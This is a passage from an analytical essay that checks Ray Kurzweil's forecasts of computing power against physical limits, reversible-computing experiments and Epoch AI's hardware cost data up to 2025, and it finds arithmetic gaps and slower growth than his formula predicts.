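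Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip, made with a conventional 22-nanometre process, handled data at 500 megahertz. A conventional driver used 1.41 times as much energy to run the same adder, which matches the 30 percent saving. It used 1.77 times as much to charge a simple bank of capacitors, a saving of 44 percent. Simulations had predicted a factor of two. In May, Kahn (2025) had reported in Fortune that Vaire's initial tests pointed to a 50 percent saving.

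The adder is a very simple circuit. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and had deliberately kept the logic basic, planning to work on it more for the second chip. Vaire is aiming for 1 gigahertz in production. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow and that adding more chips to compensate raises the cost.

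Ice River is far from computing without heat. Earley put the energy use of conventional computers at around 10^8 times the Landauer limit, and a 30 percent saving lowers that to about 7×10^7 times. Kurzweil's estimate also assumes that every bit changes 10^15 times per second, two million times as often as in Ice River, and adiabatic circuits lose more energy per operation as they run faster.

Two papers from 2026 suggest there is room for improvement. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* describes a design that would carry 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* simulates small circuits, including a two-bit multiplier, in a newer manufacturing process than Vaire's. With a realistic power supply, the simplest gate stayed within 2 percent of its ideal energy use at 3 gigahertz. The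 simulations also revealed three kinds of loss besides the one that depends on speed, including a needless recharging of the gate's output that nobody had reported before.

A superconducting memory bit has come much closer to the Landauer limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports that it flips with an estimated five times the minimum energy. But the bit works at −269 °C, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would release about 70 times as much heat into the room as it drew from the bit, which brings the total back to five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators release even more heat, and the cooling cancels much of the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

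## What the estimates do in Kurzweil's forecasts, from 2005 to 2026

Kurzweil used the physical limits to answer critics who expected the exponential growth of computing to stop, as exponential growth usually does. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiplied until the land could feed no more of them. In chapters 3 and 9 he agreed that computing has limits, but estimated that machines could become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human civilisation before reaching them. "There are limits but they're not very limiting," Kurzweil (2007) told an audience two years later.

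Kurzweil's best-known forecast, a Singularity in 2045, would not need to change if the physical limit were a trillion times lower than his estimate of 10^42 calculations per second (cps) per kilogram. The forecasts that do depend on the limit are for about 2080 and later.

### Brains as a unit of measurement

Kurzweil measures computers in human brains, so he first had to estimate how much computing a brain does. He took three estimates that start from a small part of it:

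- The roboticist Hans Moravec reckoned that the image-processing layer of the retina detects ten million edges and movements per second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each. That makes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is 75,000 times heavier than that layer, which gives about 10^14 for the whole.
- Lloyd Watts, who builds simulations of human hearing, put the work of locating sounds at 10^11 cps. At least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons do this work, which again gives about 10^14.
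- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum took 10^8 cps, or 10^4 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons that is 10^15.

To be safe, Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 cps for a machine that does what the brain does, region by region. He thought copying a particular person's mind might require simulating every connection between neurons. There are about 10^14 of these connections, each firing up to 200 times per second and needing perhaps 1,000 calculations each time, for a total of about 10^19 cps. With ten billion people, all human brains together come to 10^26 cps on the first estimate and 10^29 on the second.

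He then used these figures to show how high the limit is. In chapter 3 he wrote that a one-kilogram cold computer could perform ten thousand years of human thought in ten microseconds. Ten thousand years is about 3×10^11 seconds, so at 10^26 cps the thinking amounts to 3×10^37 calculations, which would take 30 microseconds at 10^42 cps. The difference comes from rounding, and nothing else in the book depends on it. Kurzweil worked out the time for Lloyd's ultimate laptop, rounded it up from 6×10^-14 to 10^-13 seconds, and then multiplied by 10^8 as if the laptop ran at 10^50 cps instead of 5×10^50.

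### How he arrived at 2045

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, dated the Singularity to 2045 because the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The calculation has three steps. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps. He expected the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. So:

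10^26 cps × 10^9 = 10^35 cps of new hardware per year

10^35 / 10^26 = 10^9 times all human brains

None of these steps uses the physical limit. At Kurzweil's limit of 10^42 cps per kilogram, the world's output of computers in 2045 would weigh a ten-thousandth of a gram. If the true limit were a trillion times lower, that output would weigh 100 tonnes, which is still very little for a year's production.

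Heat is a much tighter constraint. Suppose each calculation erases just one bit at room temperature, at the Landauer limit:

10^35 calculations per second × 2.9×10^-21 joules = 2.9×10^14 watts

The world uses energy at a rate of about 2×10^13 watts, and the computers made in that one year would need roughly fifteen times as much. Even at the theoretical minimum, each $1,000 computer would draw 290 kilowatts, which at five cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $127,000 a year. With the efficiency Drexler expected of his mechanical nanocomputer, the same computer would need 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large power stations. Kurzweil's 2045 forecast therefore relies on reversible computing, although it is far below his limit for a kilogram of matter.

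The choice of a billion is also open to question. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and finds it unclear why that number should mark the change. Kurzweil expected the computers produced each year to match the capacity of all human brains by the early 2030s, but decided that this would not yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence. If he had used his higher brain estimate of 10^19 cps, the same hardware in 2045 would have only a million times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts also points out that he compares one year's production of computers with all existing brains, when he should count all existing computers, though this matters little if computers last only a few years.

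### The growth formula

The appendix to the book has a formula for how much computing $1,000 buys, which Kurzweil fitted to machines of the twentieth century:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is double exponential growth, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2005 and eight months in 2045.

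Kurzweil explains the acceleration with a simple model in which the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them. Computers help people learn more, so both power and knowledge grow exponentially. If the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, the growth speeds up. But the model does not fit his own numbers. The growth rate in the formula rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, which in the model means that resources grow by 1.2 percent a year, but he puts the growth of the semiconductor industry's revenue at 18 percent a year. The formula is better understood as a curve fitted to past data than as a consequence of the model.

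The formula also gives higher values than some of the figures in the book. For 2000 it gives 10^9.4 cps per $1,000, while chapter 6 gives 10^8 for the end of the century. In 2004 Kurzweil used a $2,000 computer that ran about 2×10^9 instructions per second, or 10^9 per $1,000. The formula's figure for that year is 26 times higher.

For 2045, the formula gives 10^24.4 cps for $1,000, not 10^26. With a trillion dollars of spending, that year's new computers would be about 24 million times as powerful as all human brains, instead of a billion times. Kurzweil dates 10^26 cps for $1,000 to about 2049 in the appendix and to 2050 in another passage in chapter 3.

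The passage that sets the date starts lower than the formula, at 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, and ends higher, at 10^26 in the mid-2040s. That is a billionfold gain, or 30 doublings, in about 13 years, so computing per dollar would have to double every five months. The formula doesn't reach that rate until the 2080s. $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps in about 2061 if the amount doubled every year from 10^9 in 2005.

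### Where the ceiling does matter

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^42 cps, the full capacity of his cold computer, by 2080. The formula gives 2078 for that capacity and about 2090 for 10^50 cps. These are the first forecasts in the book that would fail if a kilogram of matter could not compute as fast as he thought.

Because the formula grows so quickly by then, even large errors in the ceiling change the date only slightly. The formula reaches 2×10^33 operations per second, the rough maximum for an unshielded kilogram giving off 1 kilowatt, in 2063, and Lloyd's 10^40 for ordinary matter in 2075. A lower ceiling would end the growth in computing per kilogram a few years or decades early, but still after 2045.

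Beyond 2090 the formula conflicts with the physical limits. In chapter 6 Kurzweil projects 10^60 cps for $1,000 by 2100. Even at Lloyd's 5×10^50 cps per kilogram, $1,000 would have to buy two million tonnes of ultimate laptops. With cold computers it would have to buy 10^18 kilograms, about a six-millionth of the mass of the Earth. Once computing per kilogram stops growing, computing per dollar can keep growing only if matter, and the work of turning it into computers, becomes almost free.

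The book is also inconsistent about the total for that time. The epilogue gives civilisation 10^60 cps in 2099, whereas chapter 6 gives it 10^69, based on 10^60 cps for each $1,000 and a trillion dollars of spending. Kurzweil says the solar system has enough matter and energy to supply the larger figure. He calculates that devoting a twentieth of one percent of its mass to computing would give 10^69 cps with cold computers and 10^77 with hot ones. But nearly all of the solar system's mass is in the Sun. A twentieth of one percent of the total is 10^27 kilograms, about six times his own figure for all the matter outside the Sun that is not hydrogen or helium.

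He also cites two designs by Sandberg that allow for heat and the time signals take to travel. Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its peak speed is 10^61 cps, or 10^36 cps per kilogram, which is a millionth of Kurzweil's figure for a cold computer. Zeus can erase at most 2.6×10^32 bits per second, so at full speed it could erase only one bit in about 4×10^28 operations. Uranos is a set of shells around the Sun with roughly a tenth of the mass of Zeus. Its speed is 10^51 cps, or 10^27 cps per kilogram.

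Kurzweil multiplies the solar system's whole mass by 10^50 cps per kilogram to get an upper bound of 10^80 cps. He expected civilisation to reach a range of 10^70 to 10^80 cps early in the twenty-second century and then expand outwards. He adopts Lloyd's estimate of 10^90 cps for the universe. In chapter 9 he says his own figures match it, since 10^70 cps for each of 10^20 stars makes 10^90 cps. They match only because he used the bottom of his range, as the top would give 10^100 cps.

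At a trillion dollars of spending a year, the formula reaches 10^90 in about 2123. Light would take billions of years to cover the distances involved. Kurzweil accepted that if nothing can travel faster than light, filling the universe with computers will take that long, and growth will "hit a wall" during the twenty-second century. He was willing to bet that a way around the speed of light exists, but he called this speculation.

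### Hardware on sale by 2026

For the start of 2026, the formula predicts 1.1×10^17 cps for $1,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the performance of the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.4×10^15 bit-operations per second on average, about an eightieth of Kurzweil's prediction. Inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two of that gap. The best value was Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6×10^15 for $1,000, though that figure is based on roughly what Google paid to procure the chip.

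The comparison favors Kurzweil, because a bit-operation is smaller than what most people call a calculation. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform by the number of bits in each, so one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16. If one 16-bit operation is counted as one calculation, $1,000 bought 9×10^13 cps, less than a thousandth of the prediction. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses a larger unit, the 32-bit floating-point operation, which handles numbers to about seven decimal places. In Kurzweil's own price figures, a calculation is roughly one computer instruction, which is far more work than the changes of state he counted in the rock.

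By the end of 2025, chips had reached the level the formula predicted for 2020 on the generous count, and were about ten years behind on the 16-bit count. The gap has been widening because these measurements do not show the expected acceleration. The formula now requires a doubling every ten or eleven months, but Epoch AI found growth of 49 percent a year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008 measured a tenfold gain in instructions per second per dollar every 5.6 years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found slower growth in floating-point operations per dollar, with a doubling every 2.07 years for graphics chips used in machine learning and every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general.

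The table starts from 1.4×10^15 cps for $1,000 at the beginning of 2026 and counts each bit-operation as a calculation. The sixteen-month column uses the doubling time that Kurzweil gave in 2024.

| cps for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 16 months | Growth of 49 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 (one brain) | 2023 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 10^26 (all human brains) | 2049 | 2074 | 2089 |
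| 10^42 (cold computer) | 2078 | 2145 | 2181 |
| 10^50 (near Lloyd's limit) | 2090 | 2180 | 2227 |

The later dates are too uncertain to treat as predictions, since they extrapolate three years of data over a century or two. Epoch AI's uncertainty range alone, from 36 to 66 percent growth a year, puts the date for 10^42 anywhere from about 2148 to 2227. But the table does show how much Kurzweil's dates depend on accelerating growth.

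Total computing power has grown faster than computing per dollar because spending has risen sharply. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025. Those chips provided 2.5×10^23 bit-operations per second, three times as much as the chips bought in 2024. If yearly purchases kept tripling, they would reach 10^26, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains, in about 2030, or about 2033 on the 16-bit count. He had forecast the early 2030s, so this part of his schedule could still turn out right.

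The same trend cannot continue to 2045. Spending rose by 63 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would exceed the world's present economic output before 2040. After that, nearly all the growth would have to come from cheaper computing. Increasing Kurzweil's trillion-dollar budget tenfold would bring his 10^35 cps forward by only about six years at the measured rate, from 2089 to 2083.

### The 2024 book and the replies to critics

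In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 and wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He also kept the idea of a physical limit. In the last of his six stages of history, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computronium, matter that computes at the greatest possible density.

In 2005 Kurzweil defined the Singularity by the total machine intelligence created in a year, but in 2024 he described people connecting their brains to computers and extending their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Extending ten billion people's minds a millionfold would take 10^32 cps at his lower estimate of the brain's computing capacity, a thousandth of the 10^35 cps in his 2005 book.

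In the new book, Kurzweil also reports slower growth than he predicted in the old one. He wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that the doubling time was about sixteen months. In 2005 he had said that computing per dollar doubled about every year, which would have made the gain over 18 years about 260,000-fold, more than twenty times what he later reported.

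Kurzweil supports his claim to be on schedule partly with the progress of AI, which had surprised even experts. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had come to agree with his date of 2029 for human-level AI. That is good evidence for the 2029 forecast, but it does not test a forecast he defined in 2005 as a quantity of computing, 10^35 cps of new hardware a year. AI could transform the world with far less new hardware than that, and that much hardware could exist without the software to use it well.

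Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that hardware alone was not enough. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and argued that brain scanning tools and models were improving exponentially too. AI Impacts objects that he never compares this progress with that of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. It names Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen as one critic who disputed the pace Kurzweil expected.

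Kurzweil told those who thought he had underestimated the brain that the error would hardly matter. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he had assumed, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21. All three figures depend on computing per dollar doubling every year, with the doublings getting faster. If computing per dollar instead grew 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the delays would be about 17, 35 and 52 years.
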